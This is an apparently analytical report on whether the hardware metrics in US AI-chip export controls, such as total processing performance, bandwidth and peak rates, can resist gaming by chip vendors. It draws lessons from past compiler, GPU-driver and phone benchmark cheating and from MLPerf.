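# Can the Hardware Metrics Used in Compute Governance Resist Vendor Gaming?

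## What the metrics are, who sets them and what counts as gaming

Compute governance tries to influence who can build and run advanced AI by controlling the computing hardware it needs. Its main instrument so far has been export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the stated default was refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Some governments also set training compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations.

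Compute governance rules depend on hardware metrics: a chip's calculation speed, data transfer speed, size and manufacturing process. The companies that sell the chips also design them and supply most of these figures. In this report, vendor gaming means any act by a seller that improves its position under a metric without the change in real capability that the metric is meant to track.

### What an AI chip does

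An AI chip multiplies large quantities of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in matrices, and training or running the network consists mostly of multiplying those matrices by others. The chip computes each entry in the result by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Ordinary processors can do this too, but an AI chip devotes much of its area to circuits that do little else.

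One example is NVIDIA's H100, which was used to train many of the large language models of 2023 and 2024. At its launch, NVIDIA (2022) described the chip as having 528 of these specialised units, which it calls Tensor Cores. For work on 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA listed a rate of 120 trillion operations per second for the chip's general-purpose cores and 1,000 trillion for its Tensor Cores.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second. The rate depends on the precision, or bit length, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed but makes rounding coarser. NVIDIA now lists the H100 at 34 teraFLOP/s for 64-bit numbers on the general-purpose cores and 3,958 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers on the Tensor Cores. The second rate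 is more than 100 times the first on the same chip, so a rule about speed has to specify which rate it uses.

The larger figure also has an asterisk, and NVIDIA explains in a footnote to the H100 datasheet that the starred rates assume sparsity and are half as high without it. Sparsity here means that the chip skips multiplications by zero, which helps only if the network contains zeros in a pattern the hardware can exploit. The advertised 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits is therefore about 990 on ordinary matrices. Both numbers are peak performance, the highest rate the chip could reach in theory, which engineers calculate from the design rather than measure in a test.

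Chips rarely reach their peak speed in real work, in large part because memory can't supply data fast enough. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits next to the processor in the same package and exchanges data with it at 3.35 terabytes per second. US rules call this rate total DRAM bandwidth. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the memory can deliver only about 1.7 trillion numbers a second, while the processor can perform 990 trillion operations a second. To run at its peak, the chip has to perform roughly 590 operations for every number it fetches. Large matrix multiplications reuse numbers that heavily, but much of the work of generating a chatbot's reply one word at a time does not.

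Another metric is interconnect bandwidth, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange partial results. The H100 connects through NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and through PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the computer, at 128 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines interconnect bandwidth as covering all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except traffic to other chips in the same package. By that definition, the H100 has about 1,028 GB/s.

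The arithmetic units sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. According to NVIDIA's launch description, the full die has 144 blocks of computing units, but NVIDIA activates only 132 in the version for large servers and 114 in the version for a standard expansion slot. Chipmakers routinely switch off parts of a die for commercial reasons, partly so that they can sell dies with a few defects. Vendors therefore already know how to lower a chip's figures if they want to do so for regulatory purposes.

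The last term, process node, is the name of a manufacturing generation, such as "7 nm". TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H100, makes it on a process called 4N. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* warns readers not to confuse this with N4, the generic process TSMC also offers. That two different processes have such similar names suggests that a node name carries little physical information.

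### Why governments regulate by numbers, and where the numbers come from

The harms that worry governments are not visible in the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified its chip controls by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and to the AI models that could help develop them. An H100 in a weapons laboratory is physically identical to one that trains a translation system. A numerical metric at least gives customs officers and exporters something to compare with a limit, and exporters can make the comparison without asking anyone.

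This only works if the number is reasonably simple. One commenter on the October 2022 controls complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed, but it still rewrote ECCN 3A090, the entry in the US export control list that covers advanced AI chips, in part to simplify the calculations. But a simple rule that uses only one or two quantities leaves a designer free to vary all the others.

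BIS usually issues chip rules first and takes public comments afterwards, arguing that a long delay would let buyers stockpile. Before and between rules it consults technical advisory committees, its formal channel to industry, and it reported working extensively with them to revise the parameters of 3A090. The regulated firms therefore have some say in which quantities the government limits. This seems hard to avoid because, as another commenter pointed out, there is much about commercial technology and supply chains that the government does not fully understand. BIS also does not always write its rules itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release, credits the text of the agency's November 2026 rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

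The vendor, or an exporter relying on the vendor, normally supplies the figures for a particular chip. To sell to China under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must report the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in the specifications since launch. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests a sample from each batch. Asking for an explanation is sensible, but a change in specifications is not suspicious in itself. The H100's memory bandwidth went from 3 terabytes per second at launch to 3.35 in the current listing, and its 64-bit rate from 30 teraFLOP/s to 34, because the launch figures were estimates.

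Vendors have a clear motive to change these numbers. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that chip and equipment makers lost substantial revenue when the controls cut their sales to China. A sharp limit concentrates that loss on the products that exceed it. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip just below the limits gets an individual review of its licence application, while a chip just above them faces a presumption of denial. Customers would not notice the technical difference between the two, but it may determine whether the vendor can sell in China.

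Vendors also have a motive to report high figures, because customers pay for them. The same company that wants a low number on a licence application wants a high one in its advertising. The H100 datasheet, for example, lists figures that assume sparsity, and discloses this with an asterisk.

### Three kinds of gaming

Designing to the threshold means legally building a product, or cutting one down, so that its figures fall just outside a rule. The best-known example is NVIDIA's H20, a reduced chip the company made for China after the 2023 limits. Enforcement cannot stop this, so the government can only choose a better metric or move the limit.

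Misstatement means reporting a false figure for a product, or one calculated by a different method from the rule's. An exporter who gave the H100's interconnect bandwidth as 900 GB/s, leaving out PCIe, would be misstating it even though that figure appears in NVIDIA's specifications. The metric itself may be sound, so the remedy is a precise definition, independent testing and a penalty.

Relabelling means changing a product's name, category or stated purpose so that a different rule applies. A seller might describe a chip as a workstation graphics card to escape a limit on chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. The chip itself is unchanged, and every reported number may be true. A regulator can respond by dropping the category from the rule or by making the seller prove the claim. BIS has done the second with chip factories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting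 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the chip's designer can use one of the permitted routes to rebut this. The November 2026 rule it summarises narrowed those routes.

Some forms of evasion don't involve gaming the metrics. According to CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to manufacture about 2 million pieces of silicon for its AI processors. Smugglers have also moved servers with restricted NVIDIA chips through Malaysia. In these cases somebody lied about the customer or the destination, and a better hardware metric would not have stopped them. Nor would it stop a Chinese firm from renting computing power from a data centre in a third country, a gap the November 2026 rule addresses.

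### Goodhart's law and its limit

The standard objection to regulating by numbers is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

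Goodhart's law is correct for chips, as far as it goes. Before any rule exists, chips with more interconnect bandwidth also tend to be better at everything else, because vendors improve all the parts together. If a rule caps bandwidth, vendors will sell chips that have low bandwidth but are strong in every other respect. Bandwidth then no longer indicates how good a chip is overall.

A cap can still limit chip capability when vendors game it. Let c₀ be the capability of the best chip a vendor could sell with no rule, and let c*(M) be the capability of the best chip it could sell while keeping the metric under a limit M. The effect of the rule, once the vendor has done everything legal to get round it, is c₀ − c*(M). Goodhart's law predicts that vendors will push up towards c*(M), but not that c*(M) will equal c₀.

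Suppose a rule allowed only half of the H100's interconnect bandwidth. A vendor could comply without changing the Tensor Cores or the memory. A customer whose model fits on one chip would lose almost nothing, but a customer training across thousands of chips would lose performance because the chips would spend longer waiting for one another. Clever software might shrink that loss, though no design could remove it entirely, so its size has to be measured. A vendor could also game a rule that restricted chips by the name of their process node, but that rule would no longer constrain anybody, because the manufacturer could change the name overnight and c*(M) would equal c₀.

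### The main US chip rules

In the table, total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's computing power, which combines its peak rate with the bit length. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres.

| Date | Rule | Quantities it limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips (ECCN 3A090) and on supercomputers | Chips: processing performance of 4,800 or more, combined with a transfer rate to other chips of 600 GB/s or more. Supercomputers: 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet |
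| October 2023 | Revision of ECCN 3A090, effective 17 November 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more. A second tier has lower limits |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | Memory bandwidth per unit of area: more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre |
| January 2025 | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Never enforced; formally rescinded November 2026 | Total TPP that a country could import; operations used to train a model, for exports of model weights |
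| April 2025 | Letters telling individual chipmakers that they needed licences for China | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or the two combined |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licence review for exports to China and Macau | TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. For each product, aggregate TPP sent to China and Macau of at most 50% of that sent to US customers |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres that give remote access to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones |

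The text of the framework in the January 2025 row stayed in the regulations for almost two years, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips. Most of its duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

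The announcement left the legal position unclear. Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect. Later that month BIS had to clarify that the older licence requirement for companies headquartered in China still applied, wherever they operated. The formal repeal came only with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

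### Four tests for a metric

A metric can track the capability of concern through a physical link, as between memory bandwidth and the speed at which a chip can run a large model, or through historical convention, as between a node name and performance. How well it tracks also depends on which capability worries the government, since a quantity that matters a great deal for training across thousands of chips may matter little for answering users' questions on a single chip.

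The cost of getting round a metric varies widely. Renaming a product costs almost nothing. Switching off some of the blocks on an existing die costs a little more and reduces the chip's real performance. Designing a new die takes years of engineering and a great deal of money. If a vendor can satisfy the metric only by selling a worse chip, the rule is working as intended.

Some metrics are easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone willing to open the package can confirm that a die measures 814 square millimetres. Confirming a peak processing rate takes a laboratory and some knowledge of the design. A company's statement about which market it intended a chip for is harder still to check, since the best evidence is in the company's own files.

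The H100 had about three times the 16-bit processing rate of its predecessor, the A100, so a limit based on the best chip on the market can describe only a mediocre one within a single product generation. The choice of metric can also become outdated. The A100's Tensor Cores did not support 8-bit FLOPs, but the H100's did, at twice the 16-bit rate. A cap on 16-bit FLOP/s written with the A100 in mind would have missed half of the H100's headline speed.

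## Theoretical peak or measured score: what benchmark gaming shows

Anyone writing a chip rule must decide early whether to limit a chip's theoretical or measured performance. The theoretical figure, peak performance, is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each completes per clock cycle and by the number of clock cycles per second. The measured figure comes from a benchmark, a standard program that testers run on different machines to compare their speed.

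Benchmarks seem like a better choice than peak performance, which doesn't account for memory or software. RTInsights' *MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) includes the common industry view that theoretical FLOPS give only a partial picture of what a system can do. The US chip limits nevertheless all use design figures. Vendors have gamed benchmarks for almost as long as benchmarks have existed, which is a good reason to be wary of putting one into law. But that history should be applied to export controls with some care, because those vendors wanted high scores and an exporter wants a low one.

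### Compilers that beat a test

In the late 1980s, buyers could not properly compare the speeds that workstation makers advertised, because nobody controlled which test programs the makers ran. Industry representatives founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to fix this, and in October 1989 it released a suite of ten programs. For each program, testers divided the running time on an old reference machine, DEC's VAX 11/780, by the running time on the new machine. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, which is the tenth root of their product.

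One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, a single line of code took up 99% of its running time. SPEC had included it to test the memory system. Large matrices do not fit in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, so the processor must repeatedly fetch data from slower main memory. Cache blocking avoids most of these fetches by dividing the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache and finishing the work on one tile before loading the next. The software company Kuck & Associates sold a tool called KAP that automatically rewrote Fortran programs this way.

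The gain was large, but only on that kind of program. *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a 1992 article by Case in the newsletter Microprocessor Report, put the improvement from KAP at a factor of five or more. The textbook's results for an IBM workstation with and without an improved compiler show a factor of more than nine. With the improved compiler, the IBM machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, and the other programs between 30 and 140 times as fast. Since the tenth root of nine is about 1.25, a buyer comparing overall scores would have seen a machine about 25% faster, even though the speed of eight of the ten programs hardly changed.

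All of this was public, and both sets of IBM results appeared in SPEC's own reports in late 1991. In January 1992 SPEC released new suites without matrix300. It also made every program read its input from disk, because matrix300's input was in the program text and an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point suite than on the old one. Case noted that vendors kept quoting the old scores because they were usually higher.

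John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, did not think this was gaming. In *gcc as benchmark?*, Mashey (1995) warned that benchmarks degrade as compiler writers make frenzied efforts to crack them, but attributed the fall of matrix300 to natural improvements in compilers. Cache blocking speeds up any program that multiplies large matrices, which is how AI chips spend most of their time. Matrix300 was therefore a bad indicator of general speed, but it would have been a roughly accurate test of AI hardware.

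In another post six weeks later, Mashey ranked the ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest. Using a benchmark to find weaknesses in a compiler, and then fixing them for everybody, is good. Changes that help almost nothing but the test rank lower. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor scored 30 to 40% higher than expected on the Dhrystone benchmark. The test spent much of its time copying one 30-character string, and the compiler writers had replaced that copy with four special instructions. Compilers that recognise the benchmark rank near the bottom. One Fortran compiler searched its input for the name "DONGARRA" (Jack Dongarra wrote the Linpack benchmark) and, if it found it, produced perfect code. The worst tricks generate incorrect code that the test's data happens not to expose.

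SPEC was still dealing with the problem almost thirty years later. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a note to well over 2,000 published results for its current processor suite, all of which used Intel's compiler. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of one program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents, to make that program run faster. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the count above 2,600. SPEC did not quantify the gain in its note, but xalancbmk is one of ten programs in the suite's integer throughput score, so even doubling its speed would raise the total by only about 7%.

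Intel's scores and the KAP scores need different treatment. SPEC bans optimisations that serve only the benchmark, so a score that relies on one is a misstatement. The KAP scores were within the rules, so SPEC could only choose a better test.

### Drivers and phones that recognise a test

There were cruder cases of benchmark gaming with graphics processors (GPUs), from which NVIDIA's AI chips were developed. A GPU depends on its driver, the vendor's software that turns a program's drawing commands into instructions for the chip. The vendor can rewrite the driver at any time, and hardly anyone outside the company can read its code.

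In 2001 the website HardOCP changed every "Quake" to "Quack" in the program file of Quake III Arena, a game that reviewers used as a speed test. On ATI's Radeon 8500 card the renamed game looked better but ran around 15% slower, according to Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3*. ATI's driver had been recognising the game and reducing the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces, so that the chip had less data to move.

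The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that the extra speed was real because every buyer got the same driver as the reviewers, and that players would have had to enlarge the picture to 400% to see the loss of image quality properly. This is a reasonable defence of the product but a weaker defence of the score, because ATI had told nobody about the trade-off until challenged, and reviewers thought they were comparing cards that did the same work. ATI soon issued a new driver. Lal Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the picture now matched that of NVIDIA's rival GeForce3 and that the two cards differed in speed by less than 4%.

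NVIDIA's own case came two years later and involved 3DMark03, a Futuremark benchmark that drew a fixed set of scenes and converted the frame rates into a score. Members of Futuremark's testing programme had a version in which they could move the camera freely. When they moved it on NVIDIA hardware, the sky cut off abruptly just outside the normal view, because NVIDIA's driver was recognising parts of the test and skipping work that the fixed camera would never show. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) lists eight such mechanisms. In some, the driver replaced the benchmark's shaders, small programs that calculate how a surface looks, with ones that needed less computation and drew a similar but not identical picture.

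Futuremark disabled the mechanisms with trivial edits that left the workload unchanged, such as swapping two registers (storage slots) in a shader. A GeForceFX 5900 Ultra's score then fell from 5,806 to 4,679. Futuremark called this a 24.1% drop, but the drop is 19.4%, and 24.1% is how much the driver had inflated the lower score. A rival ATI card's score fell by 1.9%. The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03* reported that ATI acknowledged tuning for the test and promised to remove the code.

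Futuremark issued a patched version of the benchmark and told reviewers to use it. Eleven days after the audit, it backed down and issued a joint press release with NVIDIA that cleared the chipmaker of rigging its figures (The Register, 2003). Chipmakers helped to fund 3DMark through the testing programme, which NVIDIA had left before the audit. Whatever the reason for the retreat, a small firm that depends on the industry for money and cooperation is in a weak position to accuse one of its largest companies.

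Phone makers instead made their chips actually run faster, but only during tests. In 2013 a post on the Beyond3D forum claimed that the GPU in Samsung's Galaxy S4 ran at 532 MHz in certain benchmark apps and at 480 MHz in everything else. According to Slashdot's *Samsung Caught Boosting Galaxy S4 Benchmarks*, the review site AnandTech confirmed the claim and traced the change to a file in the phone's software. Lal Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, explained that Samsung was raising the phone's heat limit for those apps so that the GPU could exceed its usual maximum. Of the makers AnandTech had worked with, all but Apple and Motorola had shipped at least one device with a similar trick for the main processor.

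Most makers stopped after the publicity, but the practice came back. XDA Developers' *Huawei P20, Huawei Nova 3, and Honor Play delisted from 3DMark* mentions that OnePlus did it again in 2017, and AnandTech caught Huawei a year later. UL, which had taken over Futuremark, then ran a private version of 3DMark that the phones could not recognise. Scores on the public version were up to 47% higher, according to Engadget's *Huawei was caught cheating on phone benchmarks*, and UL removed four models from its rankings. UL allows a phone to speed up when the work gets heavier, but not because it detects a particular app's name.

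In an unusual settlement, UL agreed to restore Huawei's scores once the company gave all its users access to the fast setting, called Performance Mode (Android Authority, 2018). Huawei could therefore make the scores accurate without changing them, by giving customers the speed it had been showing to testers.

### What benchmark organisations do about it

The simplest defence is to fix the source code, so that a vendor can choose its compiler but cannot rewrite the program. KAP got round this by rewriting the program automatically. For its 1992 suite, SPEC therefore added baseline rules, which it described as an attempt to stop vendors applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology". These rules require a vendor to use common compiler settings across the programs instead of a special setting for each test. The vendor may also publish a second, more freely tuned score.

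Disclosure makes the remaining tricks easier to spot. A typical recent result, SPEC (2025), lists the memory modules, the operating system and compiler versions, and the firmware, which had been released the month before. It also records the time of each run and that the tester had set the machine to favour performance over power use. Mashey recalled that SPEC had always insisted on publishing the result for every program, not only the total. Anyone who looked at the full list in 1991 could see that matrix300 was an outlier.

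The equivalent for AI chips is MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, so a vendor can't gain speed by making the output worse, as ATI did. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* separates a Closed division, where everybody trains the same model under the same rules, from an Open division that allows other approaches. It also separates products already available to customers from those still in development. Entrants have to share their code, and the rules forbid systems that behave differently when they recognise a benchmark. Competitors review one another's entries before publication, and MLCommons can audit them and sometimes changes results after publication.

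MLCommons also replaces its tests quickly, before vendors have had years to work on them. The April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, which measures how fast a system runs trained models, included five new models (Kanter, 2026). MLCommons (2026) announced two new training tests in June. In the November training round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its new Vera Rubin system achieved up to twice the performance of its previous generation, Blackwell Ultra.

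The rules let vendors choose what to enter. NVIDIA was the only company with results on every training test in November. In April, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different system sizes, models and test conditions, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) described the results as only partially comparable. In the September inference round, AMD came first on DeepSeek-R1 with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while NVIDIA measured its chips in groups of 288, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu.

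These scores also measure whole systems, whereas an export licence covers chips. NVIDIA's fastest DeepSeek-R1 result in April was about 2.5 million tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), using 288 GPUs. That is about 8,700 tokens a second per GPU, but this average does not show how much of the speed came from the chip and how much from the network, memory and software.

### When the seller wants a low score

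If BIS replaced its processing limit with a maximum MLPerf score, a vendor could get under it without cheating. It could submit the chip with unoptimised software, obtain the licence, and release the tuned version once customers had the chips.

Tuning makes enough difference for this to work. In its account of the April round, NVIDIA (2026) said software updates had raised performance on the same Blackwell Ultra GPUs by a factor of up to 2.7. HardverFokusz.hu reported that NVIDIA's software brought further gains of up to 1.6 times between April and September. If the limit were 100, a chip that scored just under it before tuning could eventually score almost 270. By comparison, NVIDIA's cheating in 2003 raised its score by 24%, and Huawei's in 2018 raised its scores by at most 47%.

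A vendor might report a low score without intending to. Koparkar (2026), writing for NVIDIA about Vera Rubin's first MLPerf results in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, promised customers that performance "will keep climbing" as the company improved its software. An early score for a new chip is nearly always too low, and an official reading one could not tell whether the company was holding back its best code or had not written it yet.

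None of the historical cases involves a seller hiding speed, so they are evidence only by analogy. They do show that the machinery exists. Samsung's phones ran the same GPU at two different speeds depending on the name of the app, and a vendor that reversed such a list could make a chip run slowly whenever it met the regulator's test. Testers would probably catch this by the method HardOCP used. A chip that runs every program slowly because nobody has tuned its software is a much harder case, and most of the benchmark organisations' defences are useless against it:

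| Defence | Against a seller who inflates the score | Against a seller who holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the test | Exposes a driver that speeds up for a familiar name | Exposes a driver that slows down for a familiar name, but not a chip that is slow on everything |
| Checking the output | Catches skipped or degraded work | No help, because a slow run can be perfectly correct |
| Full disclosure | Lets others repeat the run | Covers the software the seller used, not the software it kept back |
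| Review by competitors | Competitors can read the code and object | Competitors have no access to unreleased code |

The publications that investigated benchmark gaming would also have less reason to investigate it under an export limit. HardOCP, ExtremeTech (the magazine that first published suspicions about NVIDIA's driver) and AnandTech wrote for people who might buy the product, and an inflated score would have cost those readers money. Under an export limit, the buyer and seller both want a low score, because it lets the sale go through. A Chinese cloud company that knew its new chips would triple in speed after an update would have no reason to tell anybody, so detection would be left to competitors and the regulator.

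Holding back can hurt the vendor in other markets. A chip for China is often a cut-down version of one sold elsewhere, and both run largely the same software. To hide a major improvement from BIS, the vendor might have to withhold it from its American customers too, while competitors published better numbers. That would probably deter a company from withholding a big gain for years, but it would not deter one from waiting a few months, which would be enough if the licence depended on a test at launch.

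A regulator could instead hire engineers to tune each chip, or use the highest score anyone has achieved on it. The second option would make withholding pointless in the long run. But a chip that was legal in April could become illegal in September because somebody had written better code, and the vendor might have shipped a hundred thousand of them by then.

### Why the limits use peak figures

BIS gave simplicity as one reason for its 2023 rewrite of the chip entry, and a peak figure is simple. The other arguments for using a peak figure come from the record of benchmark gaming, which BIS may or may not have considered.

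The most important difference is that a benchmark score is a lower bound on what a chip can do, while a peak figure is an upper bound. A score of 100 shows that the chip can manage at least 100 with today's software. A peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second means that no software can make the chip perform more of those operations in a second. Customers reasonably want the benchmark score, but a government worried about what a weapons laboratory could eventually do with the chip needs the peak. Tuning brings a chip closer to its peak without changing the peak, so a vendor cannot lower the peak figure by withholding tuning.

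A peak figure also remains usable when a benchmark is retired. SPEC dropped matrix300 after little more than two years, and one IBM machine's floating-point score fell by 40% in the changeover, although the machine had not changed. A legal limit written in the old units would have had to be rewritten. Exporters can also calculate a peak figure before making any chips, and for products that the vendor would never enter in a public benchmark.

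Vendors can still game peak figures. NVIDIA advertises some peak rates that assume sparsity, so a loose definition of peak performance makes misstatement easier. A peak figure also depends on clock speed, which software can set. Samsung's 480 and 532 MHz clock speeds would give two peak figures for the same GPU, about 11% apart. If a vendor lowered an AI chip's maximum clock speed in firmware to stay under a limit, a later update could raise it again, and a laboratory that tested the exported chip with its original firmware would not have detected the problem. Rule-writers can close this gap by basing the peak figure on the highest clock speed the hardware can reach, unless the vendor has permanently limited it to a lower one.

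The bigger cost is that a peak figure ignores the memory bottleneck. Engineers estimate its effect with a rough formula, the roofline model:

speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is peak performance, B is the rate at which memory delivers numbers, and I is the number of operations the program performs on each number it fetches. For the H100 at 16 bits, P is 990 trillion operations per second and B is about 1.7 trillion numbers per second. On a program with an I of 100, the chip's speed therefore cannot exceed about 170 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its peak.

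An imaginary chip with half the H100's peak and twice its memory bandwidth could reach about 340 trillion operations per second on the same program, twice the H100's speed. On a program with an I of 1,000, the H100 would be twice as fast. A limit on peak performance set between the two chips' peaks would ban the H100 and allow the imaginary chip. That makes sense if the government is concerned about the second kind of program, but for the first kind it would ban the slower chip and allow the faster one.

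## Computing total processing performance

A chip has a peak rate for each bit length, and a rule that limits peak performance has to reduce these rates to a single number. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the peak rate in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already combined processing rate and bit length in its October 2022 rule, but exporters complained that they could do the calculation in more than one way. BIS agreed that its notes were inadequate and replaced them with a formula in October 2023. Its January 2026 rule on exports to China still uses the definition of total processing performance (TPP) in the notes to ECCN 3A090.

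### The formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the step A × B + C that makes up matrix multiplication. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so for most chips 2 × MacTOPS is the rate on the datasheet.

The H100, for example, has 528 Tensor Cores, each of which can perform 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At a peak of about 1.83 billion cycles per second, they perform roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the rate without sparsity is 989.5 teraFLOP/s. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,832.

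The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit values counts as working at 16 bits, so its vendor can't cite the shorter number. The length of the result no longer matters. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025), which proposes a new unit of computing performance, points out that the 2022 version used the longest input or output. The product of two 8-bit integers can take up 16 bits, so an exporter could have calculated a figure twice as high for the same chip under that version.

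If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. Without this rule, NVIDIA could have described the H100 by its 64-bit rate on the general-purpose cores. That gives a TPP of 34 × 64 = 2,176, less than half the main limit of 4,800.

The table gives figures for four chips, including the H200, which has the H100's processor with more memory, and the MI325X, made by NVIDIA's rival AMD. All rates are dense, meaning they exclude speedups from sparsity.

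| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP at 16 bits | 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 624 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 2,600 | 20,800 |

The two TPP columns match because halving the bit length doubles the rate on these chips, so a vendor gains nothing by quoting one precision instead of the other. In BIS's example, a chip likewise reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits.

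The MI325X needs more care because its TPP is only about 1% below the January 2026 limit of 21,000. That limit corresponds to 1,312.5 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, and AMD's figure of 1,300 is rounded, so an exporter has to work from the exact rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the MI325X, along with the H200, as an example of a chip below the limit, which is evidence of how the agency calculates TPP.

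### What to add up

BIS tells exporters to add the TPP of every processing unit on the integrated circuit. This is easy to apply to a chip with one die, but many recent chips have several. The MI325X has its computing units on eight dies, each with a TPP of about 2,600. If each die counted as a separate circuit, none would reach the 4,800 threshold.

The natural reading of BIS's rules is that a package with several dies counts as one integrated circuit, although BIS never states this in its notes on TPP. Its definition of performance density divides a chip's TPP by the area of its "logic dies", in the plural, which makes sense only if one circuit can contain several. The control list's general examples of integrated circuits also include multichip ones. On this reading, a vendor can't lower a chip's TPP by splitting the processor into several dies in the same package.

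A vendor can stay under the limit by splitting a processor into separate packages on the same board. For boards and computers, BIS checks whether any single chip meets the limit and does not add the chips together. Two chips with a TPP of 4,700 each would fall below the 4,800 limit, although their combined TPP would be 9,400. Vendors have built boards like this for other reasons. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, mentions NVIDIA's old K80, a board with two GPU dies that communicated through a relatively slow switch.

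BIS added its limit on performance density partly to address the use of many small chips. According to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, exporters must also report the total TPP of all the chips in an item, but only when they apply for a licence. Officials can use that total to see how much computing power an application involves, but the requirement does not cover boards that need no licence.

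Del Sozzo and colleagues do not add the performance of the general-purpose cores to that of the specialised cores when computing TPP, because the two rates cannot be combined on NVIDIA's chips. Including the general-purpose cores would raise the H100's TPP by 1,920, or about 12%, based on NVIDIA's launch figure of 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second for them. BIS also seems to leave these cores out. AMD's chips have both kinds of core too, and the MI325X is only about 200 below the limit of 21,000, so counting its general-purpose cores would almost certainly have taken it over.

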